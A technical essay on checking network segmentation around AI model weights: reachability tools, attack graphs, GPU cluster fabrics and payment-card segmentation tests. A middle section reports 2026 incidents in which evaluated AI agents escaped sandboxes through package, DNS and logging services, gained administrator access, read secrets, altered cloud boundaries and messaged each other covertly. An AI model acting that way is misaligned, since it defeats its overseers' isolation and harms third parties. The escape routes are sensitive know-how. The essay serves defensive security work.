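Many organisations instead run Batfish periodically on the latest snapshot. Some that check planned changes also do this, because engineers often change devices outside the normal process. In a network that has grown over many years, Batfish invariably finds errors. Brown and colleagues observe that engineers leave most of these in place unless the risk is serious, but are more willing to fix errors that have just appeared. A developer's first analysis of an old network is therefore likely to produce a long list, and someone will have to separate the errors that open paths between zones from those that are only untidy configuration.

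Batfish can also produce too many results. If an engineer checks whether host A can always reach service B, a complete search may find a failure because a switch drops packets that A sends with a forged source address. That result is correct but rarely what the engineer wanted to know, and many such results can hide a real problem. Batfish therefore limits its searches by default to addresses and locations it treats as likely for the query, and uses different defaults for security queries. An engineer who checks whether the office can reach storage should still find out what the defaults exclude, since an intruder who controls a laptop can send packets that no ordinary program would send.

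### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Around 2012, when Microsoft was building the network for its Azure cloud, engineers still reviewed changes to access lists by hand. According to Microsoft, a tool called SecGuru replaced these reviews with automated analysis. SecGuru turns an access list into a logical formula and uses a solver to compare it with a contract, a short statement of traffic that the list must allow or deny. For example, one contract requires the list to block customers' machines from reaching the remote-login port on management devices, much like a "no" in the allowed-flow table.

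*Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2015) reports that SecGuru ran more than 40,000 checks a month, after every router update and also daily. Each check took between 150 and 600 milliseconds, so a month of checks needed less than seven hours of computing. SecGuru raised about one alert a day while Microsoft was building out its data centres. A typical alert identified three to five wrong address ranges, containing some 16,000 addresses in total. The contracts rarely changed, but the addresses changed often, so a correct address list could become wrong within months without any change in policy.

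SecGuru can also compare two versions of a list. If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of packets that the old and new versions permit, the tool calculates

P₂ ∧ ¬P₁ (newly permitted) and P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ (newly denied).

Microsoft used SecGuru to shrink an old corporate access list from roughly 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage. Comparing the list before and after a deletion is useful here because engineers are usually afraid to delete a rule whose purpose nobody remembers. If both versions allow the same packets, the rule made no difference. Otherwise, the engineer can see which packets the rule affected.

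It is easy to make mistakes when comparing two versions of an access list by hand. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that drops packets arriving from the internet with a forged internal source address. The rule covers 171.64.0.0/15, and an engineer narrows it to 171.64.0.0/18 because two ranges, 171.64.64.0/18 and 171.64.128.0/17, now belong to networks that connect over the internet. The paper gives those two ranges as the difference between the versions. But a /15 range contains 131,072 addresses, from 171.64.0.0 to 171.65.255.255. The narrower rule keeps 16,384 of them, and the two reassigned ranges account for another 49,152. The remaining 65,536 addresses, all of 171.65.0.0/16, also lose the rule's protection, unless another rule covers them. The example is only an illustration, but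 a reviewer could easily approve such a change in a real access list.

In production, monitoring servers regularly fetch the configurations of Azure's devices, and any change triggers a check. The alert shows exactly how the list differs from the contract, so the operator can see what to correct. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a network of thousands of routers and firewalls serving millions of machines.

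SecGuru examines each access list separately, so in the six-zone example it would find the exception that opens port 443 on some storage servers, but not a forgotten router that bypasses the firewall. An access-list check is evidence about a boundary only if all traffic between the two zones must pass through the devices with those lists.

To check routing, Microsoft uses the regular design of its data centres. Each rack has a router, the racks form clusters, and further layers of routers connect the clusters. Bjørner and Jayaraman describe contracts for single routers in this hierarchy. For instance, a rack's router must send traffic for another cluster to the layer above, and routers at the same layer of a cluster must treat addresses within the cluster alike. If every router along the way meets its contract, the traffic arrives, and Microsoft can show this without modelling the whole network.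 Checking routers individually also reveals dormant errors. Several routers in a group of backups can have errors that nobody notices until the last correct one goes offline.

These checks use routing tables taken from the routers themselves, about 500 gigabytes a day in 2015, so they don't depend on simulating the routing protocols. *Validating datacenters at scale* (2019) describes the later version of this system, RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers), which runs the local checks in parallel and needs no global snapshot. In slides on operating a very large cloud network, Tantsura (2022) describes a similar checker that continuously covers more than 100,000 devices and starts a repair when it finds an error. He also describes how engineers test a change before deployment by applying it to an emulated replica of the network, which a solver then verifies.

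Bjørner and Jayaraman warn that their contracts don't carry over to arbitrary networks. A training cluster may well have a regular enough layout for local contracts, but an office network that grew floor by floor probably doesn't. The AI developer most needs to know whether segmentation holds at the boundary between the two.

### Cloud rules and container clusters

Part of an AI developer's network may exist only as settings in a cloud account. Batfish can read Amazon's virtual networks, and one of the 11 timed networks is a hybrid cloud that combines them with Cisco routers. Cloud customers can also use services run by their providers, such as Oracle's Network Path Analyzer, which uses Batfish for its calculations, and Amazon's Reachability Analyzer.

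Many training clusters add another layer of rules through Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a pool of machines. It runs them in small groups of containers called pods, and its network policies control which pods may exchange traffic. Brown and colleagues list routers, switches, firewalls, load balancers and Amazon's cloud as the device types in their 11 networks. They list no Kubernetes clusters, so their results provide no evidence about how well Batfish would model one.

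The policies themselves are easy to express as a formula. Standard Kubernetes policies only allow traffic, and their order doesn't matter. A pod that no policy selects accepts connections from everywhere. Once at least one policy for incoming traffic selects it, the pod accepts whatever any of those policies allows. For a packet x to a pod d, the receiving side of the rule is therefore

accept(x) = ¬selected(d) ∨ allow₁(x) ∨ allow₂(x) ∨ …,

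where the allow terms come from the policies that select d. A policy on the sender's side can still block the packet.

Kubernetes network policies select pods by label, so a misspelled label can make a policy select no pods and leave the intended pod open to all traffic. This mistake is similar to the university's misspelled list, and an analysis that evaluates the labels will find it. But Kubernetes leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin, and some plugins ignore network policies altogether. A program that reads only the policies would then report a closed boundary in a cluster where every pod can reach every other. The analysis has to include the plugin and the workloads that bypass cluster policy.

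### Errors in the analysis tools

An analyzer's model of a router can be wrong in the same way. Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021) used their program, Metha, to test three tools for such errors: Batfish, a research tool called NV, and C-BGP, which simulates BGP routing. Metha generates small network configurations, runs each one in both the tool and real Cisco or Juniper router software on virtual machines, and compares the resulting routing tables. When the tables differ, it removes configuration statements until only the few that cause the difference remain.

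There are too many possible configurations to test them all, so Metha limits most numbers to a minimum, a maximum and one value in between, and then chooses tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For Batfish, with four routers and Cisco configurations, this took 1,794 tests of about two minutes each and revealed 20 errors. The same number of random configurations revealed three, mainly because random configurations tend to contradict themselves, which leaves the simulated routers little to calculate.

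Over all its runs, Metha found 62 errors:

| Tool | Errors | Crashes | Silent errors | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 29 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| NV | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| C-BGP | 3 | 0 | 3 | unknown |

When Birkner and colleagues published their results, some of the developers were already using Metha's minimal configurations to find and fix the errors. The 52 silent errors are more worrying than the rest because the tool produces a wrong result without warning. In one, Batfish ignored a setting that changes which routing protocol takes precedence on a router, so the forwarding it calculated could be completely wrong.

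A silent error in Batfish could make it report a boundary that didn't exist. Birkner and colleagues constructed a network in which zone 51 held critical infrastructure, and every other zone's border router should have had an access list blocking traffic to it. Zone 10's router lacked the list. It also had a leftover statement configuring it to announce a single summary route for half of all IPv4 addresses, including zone 51's. While a summary route is active, the router discards packets addressed to that range if it has no better route for them. A real router activates the summary only if it has learned a more specific route in the range through BGP, which this one hadn't, so traffic from zone 10 could reach zone 51. Batfish activated the summary because of a route from another source, calculated that the router would discard the packets, and reported zone 51 as isolated.

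A rough upper bound that ignores routing, as Xie and colleagues suggest, would have correctly reported the path as open, because zone 10 has no access list. For the few boundaries that matter most, it seems worth requiring that the filters alone block the traffic, so that the result doesn't depend on a model of routing, which is where Metha found the errors.

Metha tested static routes, OSPF, BGP and the policies that control route announcements, and it compared only routing tables. Its counts therefore don't measure how accurately the tools model filters. Errors in how the tools handle access lists, stateful firewalls or address translation wouldn't have appeared in the routing tables unless they also changed the routes.

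### Comparing the model with real devices

Most of the modelling errors that Brown and colleagues saw came from combinations of settings that the manufacturers' documentation doesn't cover, such as a reference to a routing policy that nobody has defined. The misspelled list at the university was a problem of this kind, and Batfish could flag it as serious only because its model included what the router does when the list is missing. Brown and colleagues rarely saw errors caused by differences between versions of router software, although people often attribute modelling errors to them.

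By 2019, the developers of Batfish were looking for such cases systematically. Network engineers build small laboratory networks with real router software, using recommended configurations and plausible departures from them. They record the configurations, the resulting routes, and the ping and traceroute results. The developers then check that Batfish predicts the same results from the configurations. They do the same with data from customers' live networks, and repeat all the comparisons every day in case a code change has broken something.

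An AI developer can apply this method to its own network by collecting each router's actual forwarding table along with its configuration. If the table differs from the one the analysis predicts, then the model is wrong, the router has a fault, or the two files were collected at different times. A match is evidence that the model is right about the network's current state, but the model could still be wrong about what happens after a link fails. Birkner and colleagues similarly note that Hoyan, a verifier that its operators continuously compare with a live network, is checked only against situations that have actually occurred.

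Batfish also has two ways to calculate what happens to a packet. One works with sets of packets, and the other follows a single packet from router to router. The developers run both and investigate any disagreement, which has revealed errors in the treatment of address translation and some unusual kinds of routing. But both methods start from the forwarding tables that Batfish has calculated. If a table wrongly contains the discard route from the zone 51 example, both methods will drop the packet, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

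Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the testing does not guarantee a correct model. They think it has worked well, because users report few modelling problems and a growing number of people use the tool. This is weak evidence about false assurance, because users seldom notice it.

### Errors found and errors missed

Nearly all the results from real networks come from the tools' own developers. The people who built Batfish reported its results, and Microsoft's engineers and researchers reported SecGuru's. The university operators confirmed most of the Batfish findings on their networks, but they assessed only what Batfish had reported. Nobody independently checked the configurations for errors it had missed. Microsoft gave a figure of one alert a day for SecGuru but no figure for openings that passed its checks, so we can't calculate what share of errors either tool catches.

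The choice of networks probably also makes the tools look better than they are. Researchers can only report on networks whose operators share their configurations and whose devices the tool can read. The original Batfish couldn't read 10 of the 11 networks in the later comparison. A study in 2015 would have left those networks out, so its results wouldn't have shown the failures.

The universities' inconsistencies and Microsoft's contracts for routers concern whether wanted traffic arrives, so most of the errors found are of a different kind from those that matter for segmentation. The access-list contracts come closest to the packet claim, that no forbidden packet passes. For an AI developer, the results are good evidence that working networks contain errors their operators don't know about, and that the tools can find some of them quickly. The results don't show how often an office network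 can reach stored model weights by mistake.

A developer can get a rough detection rate for its own setup by planting errors. One engineer copies the configurations, adds openings between zones that the policy keeps apart, and gives the copy to the colleagues who run the analysis. Nothing changes on the real network, because the program only reads files. If the engineer plants 20 openings and the analysis reports 17, the team can trace the three misses to queries that were too narrow or settings that the program interpreted incorrectly. The planted errors should include some that are harder to detect, such as misspelled list names and leftover summary routes, because plain permit rules are easy to find. The exercise can't measure the effect of a device that is missing from the snapshot, because the engineer can only plant errors in collected files.

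## Paths through permitted services, credentials and cluster fabrics

The path from a researcher's laptop to the weights runs through connections that the policy allows, so even a flawless reachability analysis would show no violation. To check the path claim, a defender has to follow chains of steps, many of which depend on things that no router configuration contains, such as saved logins, software flaws, file permissions and the separate high-speed networks inside a GPU cluster.

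### The transitive closure of the allowed-flow table

Xie and colleagues' packet calculation intersects the filters along a path because a single packet has to get through all of them. An intruder who takes over a machine at each stop sends new packets from there, so the policy only has to permit each step separately. The pairs of zones connected by such chains form the transitive closure of the allowed-flow table.

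Let R(i,j) be true if the table permits zone i to open connections to zone j. Warshall's algorithm, a standard method, takes each zone k in turn as a possible stopover and updates every pair:

R(i,j) ← R(i,j) ∨ (R(i,k) ∧ R(k,j)).

In the six-zone example, only two of the stopovers add anything.

| Stopover | New pair | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| A (access hosts) | O→T | O→A→T |
| A | O→P | O→A→P |
| T (training) | A→S | A→T→S |
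| T | O→S | O→A→T→S |

No zone may connect to O or M, and S and P may not connect to any other zone, so no path can pass through any of these four. Paths through the other zones raise the number of reachable pairs from nine to 13, and one of the new pairs is O→S (office to storage). The other 17 pairs remain unreachable.

The table leaves out the package mirror's permission to fetch software from the internet. If we add the internet as a seventh zone I, with P→I permitted, the closure also gains T→I, because a training machine can reach P. O, A and M gain a route to I through P in the same way. S still can't open a connection to anything, but a training machine can read the weights from S and send them to the internet through P.

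The closure overstates some access because it assumes that anyone who can connect to a zone can take over a machine there. It also misses some paths, because control can pass in the opposite direction to a connection. A training machine runs software it downloads from P, so someone who controls P might gain control of T without opening a connection to it. If we treat all nine permitted pairs as two-way, the six zones form one connected group and all 30 pairs are open. That is useless as a test result, so the defender has to look at what each service lets the two sides do to each other. For the mirror, it matters whether training machines check that each package was signed with a key the mirror doesn't hold.

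### Adding accounts, credentials and flaws

An attack graph replaces zones with particular machines, accounts and programs. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, describe a tool that derives such a graph from facts and rules. Like the first version of Batfish, it uses Datalog. The facts include which machines can connect to each other, so a reachability analysis can supply part of the input. Two typical rules, in words, are:

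- If the intruder controls machine x, x can open a login connection to machine y, and x holds a working credential for an account on y, then the intruder controls that account.
- If the intruder controls machine x, x can connect to a service on machine y, and the service has a flaw that lets a caller run code, then the intruder controls the account under which the service runs.

The intruder can make a step if every condition of at least one rule for that step holds. The graph therefore uses "and" junctions to join the conditions of a rule and "or" junctions to join alternative rules. Known facts are at the leaves, and the intruder's goal is at the root.

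For the six-zone example, a much simplified graph needs four facts. Let k mean that the laptop holds a working login for an access host, and f that the login service on the access host has an exploitable flaw. Let j mean that an intruder on the access host can submit jobs as a researcher, and r that those jobs can read the weights. The intruder gets a copy of the weights if

(k ∨ f) ∧ j ∧ r.

The developer can make this false by removing r, j, or both k and f. Removing j would stop the research. Removing k is harder than it looks, because even if the login requires a hardware key, an intruder can use a session the researcher has already opened. Removing r, the permission to read the weights, is the best option, since most researchers' jobs probably don't need to read the most valuable model's weights as ordinary files.

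The calculation stays manageable because the rules assume that an intruder never loses anything they have gained. With 1,000 machines and three levels of privilege on each, the program has to determine at most 3,000 facts about what the intruder controls. Tracking every combination of those facts could mean tracking 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Ou and colleagues report that once the data are in place, the analysis takes seconds for networks with thousands of machines. On a real network with hundreds of users, their tool found a policy violation that software flaws had made possible, and the administrators took action.

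To set f, the tool needs to know which flaws exist and which machines have them. Ou and colleagues considered it essential for the tool to read formal descriptions of flaws from the people who report bugs, and their tool could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in one such collection, OVAL. A vulnerability scanner can then identify which machines have which flaws. Sommestad and Sandström tested the practical usefulness of attack graphs built this way, using the scanner Nexpose and a description of the network's topology to supply MulVAL's input. Such a graph omits any flaw the scanner missed. If nobody has yet discovered the flaw in the login service, f is false in the model. When a developer removes k, the model will then show no path, even though an intruder who finds the flaw can still get in.

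A defender can partly work around this by assuming flaws that nobody has found. The program runs once for each service, with a hypothetical flaw in that service, and lists the services where a single unknown flaw would open a path to the weights. A developer with 40 services needs 40 runs, or 820 if it also tries every pair. At three seconds a run, the 820 runs would take 41 minutes. The inventory of credentials is probably a bigger obstacle than the running time. Somebody has to find out which keys are in which home directories, and the inventory goes out of date whenever a researcher copies a key.

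### Parts of a GPU cluster that an IP model can miss

Reachability tools mostly model IP packets that pass through routers, switches and firewalls. A GPU cluster can also move data in ways these models omit, and each needs its own check.

InfiniBand is a fast network that many clusters use alongside Ethernet. It has its own switches and addresses, and a central program called the subnet manager calculates the forwarding tables. Its nearest equivalent to an access list is the partition key, a 16-bit number assigned to a port. The lower 15 bits identify a partition, and the top bit distinguishes full members from limited ones. Two ports with keys a and b can communicate if

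(a mod 2¹⁵ = b mod 2¹⁵) ∧ (a ≥ 2¹⁵ ∨ b ≥ 2¹⁵),

which means that they belong to the same partition and at least one is a full member. If the storage servers are full members and the compute nodes are limited ones, every node can reach storage but the nodes can't reach each other through that partition. A port can hold several keys, so a pair of ports is open if any of their keys match.

OpenSM, a common open-source subnet manager, makes every port a full member of a default partition if it can't find or read its partition file. Losing this file during a rebuild could therefore connect zones that the developer meant to separate, without stopping any job. To verify the partitions, an engineer should read the key table from every port over the fabric, work out which ports have matching keys, and compare the result with the allowed-flow table. The engineer should also check that an ordinary compute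 node can't change the key tables, and test whether two machines in different partitions can exchange data before and after a restart of the subnet manager.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine's network adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system in each transfer. The operating system's firewall doesn't inspect this traffic, so a reachability analysis that counts the firewall as a barrier will give false assurance. A switch can still filter one common variant, which runs over Ethernet and sends UDP packets to port 4791. The engineer can test the host firewall by setting it on one test machine to block another, then trying both an ordinary connection and an RDMA transfer. Many RDMA test programs first exchange settings over an ordinary TCP connection, so the engineer has to leave that one TCP port open. Otherwise the test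 fails and the boundary looks closed.

Kubernetes pods normally have their own network addresses, and network policies apply to those addresses. A pod that uses the host's network shares its node's address, and most network plugins don't apply pod policies to it. Some training jobs run this way to use the fast adapters directly. The defender should list all running pods that use the host's network and compare them with the few system components that need to. They should also try to start such a pod from an ordinary researcher's account, and the cluster should refuse the request.

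Pods can also have secondary interfaces, often for the fast network. Standard Kubernetes policies usually cover only the main interface, so a forbidden connection may fail there and succeed on another. A server with eight fabric adapters, two Ethernet ports and a management controller has 11 network ports, and a probe that follows the default route tests only one. To cover the rest, the tester has to list the interfaces from inside a pod and on its node, then try each forbidden connection on every interface.

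The management controller needs a separate check. It is a small computer inside the server that can restart the server or reinstall its software, and it normally belongs to the management zone. The server's operating system can often reach the controller over an internal link, which creates a step from T to M that crosses no switch. An engineer logged in to a compute node can test whether that link is active and which requests the controller accepts over it.

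Shared storage can connect two zones that never exchange a packet. If training machines and a separate evaluation cluster mount the same file system, a program in one can write a file that a program in the other reads. If the file is a script or part of a software environment, the second cluster may run it. Guo and colleagues' warning about rogue machines applies here too. The defender can put a harmless marker file in one zone and look for it from all the others. They can also try to mount the file system from a machine that isn't on the server's list, and check whether the administrator account on a compute node can read another user's files.

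### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks used an internal package service, which they were allowed to access, to reach the internet and then the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents started inside the research environment, so the incident doesn't show a path from an office laptop to the weights. But a thief who has reached a training machine would face the same boundary on the way out.

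In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through a proxy service. In the six-zone example, this is T→P with P→I. The isolation relied on the assumption that a workload without direct internet access had none at all. In its August technical report, for which the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, OpenAI acknowledged that this was insufficient and said that workloads could reach and exploit shared services that might provide "transitive paths" to the outside.

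An attack graph that included only published flaws would probably have missed this path, because the flaws in the package service were previously unknown. A graph that assumed a flaw in that service would have shown the path if its input data also recorded that the service itself had internet access.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in the package service, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports or machines in turn. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the package service to move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both episodes as missed warnings,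 and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This case is relevant to the intruder claim because the activity continued even after people had read and investigated the alert.

The package service failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. While restoring it, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access, and they took the service offline. They removed a credential that many workloads shared, blocked the vulnerable functions, and restricted the requests that agents could make. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. (The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the technical report's log is more detailed.) Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached an outside website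 again.

OpenAI describes no boundary test between the rebuild and the restart. Its log lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, but these may not have been tests. A test that repeated the earlier method would probably have found that the boundary held, because responders had blocked that method. The agents later got out through a different flaw in the same service. In the attack graph, the repair removed one known flaw but left the steps T→P and P→I in place, so any other suitable flaw in P would reopen the path.

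Agents then used credentials to get further into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. In a separate run that day, agents found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. A developer that closes a path therefore also has to find and replace every credential that an intruder could have copied while it was open. Agents also created load balancers (devices that distribute incoming connections) in OpenAI's cloud account, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. An analysis of the existing rules could not have accounted for this, because the workloads were able to change the boundary itself.

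OpenAI's first remedies were drastic. From 20 July, it initially denied workloads in the affected environment all outbound access, and later removed the package service from that environment entirely. The plan that it published in August has more lasting changes:

- Technical controls must keep high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through other systems, apart from a cached service for specific workflows.
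- Two separate layers block the traffic, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a fault in either doesn't open the boundary.
- Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that workloads can still reach.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for environments that met the new standard.

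A developer that needs packages could instead change the direction of a connection. Suppose it splits the mirror into P₁, which serves the training machines, and P₂, which downloads packages from the internet and pushes approved ones to P₁. The permissions are then T→P₁, P₂→P₁ and P₂→I. P₁ isn't allowed to open any connections, so the closure no longer contains T→I. Data could still leave in P₁'s replies to P₂, but this channel is much narrower, and P₂ can accept a short confirmation and discard everything else. A training machine could still receive a malicious package, so the developer also needs the signature check.

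### Evaluations with isolation that nobody had checked

At OpenAI, a package service with unknown flaws separated the agents from the internet. Other developers found cases where the separation they had assumed didn't exist. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions Google among the companies that have reported AI misbehaviour.

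These failures call for a different check from the one OpenAI needed. A single probe from inside an environment can reveal, before the run begins, that a configuration error has given it direct access to the internet, but it won't reveal an unknown flaw in a permitted service. The probe takes almost no effort, so a developer could require it before any run that relies on isolation.

Anthropic later widened its review to evaluations beyond cybersecurity. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes what Anthropic reported in October. In one case, a model used a URL-shortening service to bypass the limits of its web tool. In another, a model encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool and ran its own commands on the server. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and knew of no effect on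 customer data or its internal systems. It restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and moved some public evaluations offline.

Anthropic also tested its new detection and blocking tools against the reported cases, and the tools blocked all of them. This is a sensible first test, but it covers only methods Anthropic already knew about.

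### Connections that a closed environment still needs

OpenAI's stronger boundary failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run used a misconfigured name service to question an outside chatbot. A name service (DNS) translates website names into network addresses, and this one forwarded queries to outside servers. People tend to leave name services out of an allowed-flow table because almost every machine needs them. This one provided another transitive path, from the training environment to a server that could reach the internet.

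Monitoring again worked better than the response. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, the system raised an alert within about 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work as intended, and there was confusion about whether to halt the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. DNS queries carry little data, so the delay mattered less here than it would have on a faster path.

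Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved domains and record types. OpenAI says that either block would have prevented the outside access. It also paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web that models use in place of the live internet during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI still kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its red-teaming agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After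 A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) sounds more reassuring, saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

The path claim was false, because a chain through a logging or authentication service could lead outside. The intruder claim may have been true if the monitors would have caught anyone who used the chain. That claim then depended on people or automatic controls stopping the activity in time, which they had failed to do in June and again in September.

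The agents also found ways to escape from virtual machines and to pass messages between isolated tasks through a processor cache that the tasks shared. No firewall, partition key or list of services would include that cache connection. But Diario TI describes tests on isolated copies of the infrastructure, with code and configuration details provided. According to ynet, in most of the communication tests the researchers pointed the agents to possible channels or gave them a method. The tests are good evidence that such paths existed, but weaker evidence that an agent or intruder would have found them without this help.

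OpenAI says it has since patched software, tightened network restrictions and told vendors about the flaws. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sandboxing is still the main safeguard for models during research.

The closure calculation should also include the remaining connections. Suppose the developer in the six-zone example splits its package mirror as described, then adds a logging service L that training machines may write to and that forwards records to an outside provider. The new permissions T→L and L→I restore the route from training to the internet that the split had removed. An engineer who compares snapshots before approving the change would see new traffic from T to L and from L to the internet, both as intended, but only recalculating the closure would show T→I.

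## Probing the boundaries: segmentation tests on the payment-card model

The closure calculation assumes that the network blocks every connection the allowed-flow table forbids. Reachability analysis supports that assumption only as far as its snapshot and device models are accurate, so the developer also needs segmentation tests on the real equipment. The payment-card industry has the most developed rules for such tests, and companies that handle card numbers have had to follow some version of them for about a decade. Most of the method also applies to networks that hold model weights, which the rules don't cover.

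### What the payment-card standard counts as isolated

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (version 4.0.1, 2024) applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to any others that could affect its security. It doesn't require segmentation. But a company with a flat network has to include the whole network in its assessment, while a company that has isolated its card systems can leave the rest out. Isolation therefore saves money, which gives companies a reason to overstate how isolated their card systems are. That may be why the testing rules are so detailed.

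A system counts as isolated only if compromising it couldn't affect the protected zone. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) says the isolation must hold even against an attacker with administrator access to the outside system. It advises companies to assume everything is in scope until they verify otherwise, and warns that attackers often start from systems the company had declared out of scope.

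If we apply this definition to the six-zone example, with the weights in storage (S) in place of the card data, no zone is out of scope. Training (T) and management (M) may connect to S. The access hosts (A) can submit jobs to T, and the package mirror (P) supplies software that T runs. A laptop in the office zone (O) can reach the login service on A, which may have a flaw that an attacker could exploit without a login. The developer could exclude the finance department's laptops only by moving them to a new zone that has no access to A.

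The definition is thus close to the path claim. To verify it, the Council suggests finding live machines and scanning their ports. These techniques mostly test the packet claim, so a company can pass the scans without meeting the definition.

### Who has to test, and how often

Four requirements in the standard concern tests of separation:

| Requirement | Applies to | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
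| 11.4.5 | every company that relies on segmentation | 12 months |
| 11.4.6 | service providers | 6 months |
| A3.2.4 | companies that a card brand or a merchant's bank singles out | 6 months |
| A1.1.4 | service providers whose customers share systems | 6 months |

Requirements 11.4.5 and 11.4.6 differ only in the interval between tests. The test must cover every segmentation control in use, follow a written method, and confirm that the controls isolate the protected zone from all out-of-scope systems. It must also check any isolation between systems with different security levels. The tester can be an employee or a contractor but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) describes independence as separation from the management of the target systems, so an outside firm that helped to install a firewall can't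 test it. At an AI developer, the network team shouldn't test its own rules, but a security team with a different manager could.

Service providers have had to test segmentation every six months since February 2018. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that service providers' networks tend to be larger and more complex and to change more often, which makes segmentation more likely to fail. That description fits a training cluster much better than a shop, so six months seems the more suitable maximum interval between tests for an AI developer.

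A3.2.4 is for companies that, for example, handle very large volumes of card data or have had repeated breaches. Its text, reproduced in WithPCI's *A3.2.4 If segmentation is used, PCI DSS scope is confirmed as follows*, rules out the "customized approach", in which a company meets the aim of a requirement in its own way. The standard often allows that approach for other requirements.

The first three requirements also call for a test after any change to the segmentation controls. For a busy cluster, this is far more demanding than testing at the required interval. If engineers edit the boundary rules ten times a week, a literal reading requires ten tests a week, and the developer would have to automate most of them.

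A1.1.4 concerns the separation between customers on shared equipment. The Council suggests that the provider create temporary mock-up environments and try to reach one from another. An AI developer could do the same with two dummy research projects on one cluster, or with two dummy evaluations that should not be able to exchange messages.

### Cloud accounts and zero-trust networks

In a cloud network, the boundary is a group of settings, and anyone who can edit them can open it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) therefore says that port scans between virtual networks are not enough. The tester should also consider attacks on the cloud console, on the master account that controls a company's other accounts, and on the systems that build and deploy software. Suppose the developer's cloud rules block O→S,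 but an engineer can change them from a laptop. Every probe from O to S will fail, yet someone who controls that laptop can open the boundary in a minute. OpenAI's agents made this kind of change when they created load balancers in its cloud account.

Some cloud programs run only for the seconds it takes to handle a request. If the settings would let such a program connect to a protected system, the Council counts it as connected, even when it isn't running. A scan is likely to miss it because there is usually no machine to scan from, so the tester has to find the program in the settings and start it.

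Many developers also define their cloud networks in text files, which a tool turns into the actual settings. The Council warns that a simple edit to such a file can accidentally remove a segmentation control. It recommends automatically detecting changes to these controls and checking after each change that the segmentation is still intact.

Zero-trust networks don't trust a request just because of where it comes from, so they need a different kind of probe. Software close to each service checks who is asking, and often the condition of their device, before it lets the request through. A plain port scan can therefore overstate or understate what an attacker can reach. A proxy may accept every connection and then refuse the request, so the port looks open to someone who can't use it. A service may also reject the scanner but accept an attacker who uses a credential stolen from a researcher.

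The tester therefore has to vary the identity as well as the address. With 12 staff roles, 40 services and three device conditions (up to date, out of date and unknown), there are 1,440 combinations. A script can try them all in minutes, but writing down the right result for each one is probably harder. The Council also wants testers to check that each step from one machine to the next requires authentication.

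### The inventory and the test machines

A segmentation test starts with documents. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests giving the tester a network diagram, a data-flow diagram, the services that should be visible at the perimeter, the ways authorised users get in, and a list of the segments that should be isolated. It sees little value in tests where the tester starts with no information, because they take longer and give less accurate results. For the AI developer, the main documents are the allowed-flow table and the zones' address ranges.

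The tester then checks the inventory against other records, such as address assignments, the cloud provider's list of accounts, and the machines that each switch has detected. A scan from inside each zone can also find machines that the firewall hides from outside. An unexpected machine is a finding in itself, since somebody connected it without going through the change process.

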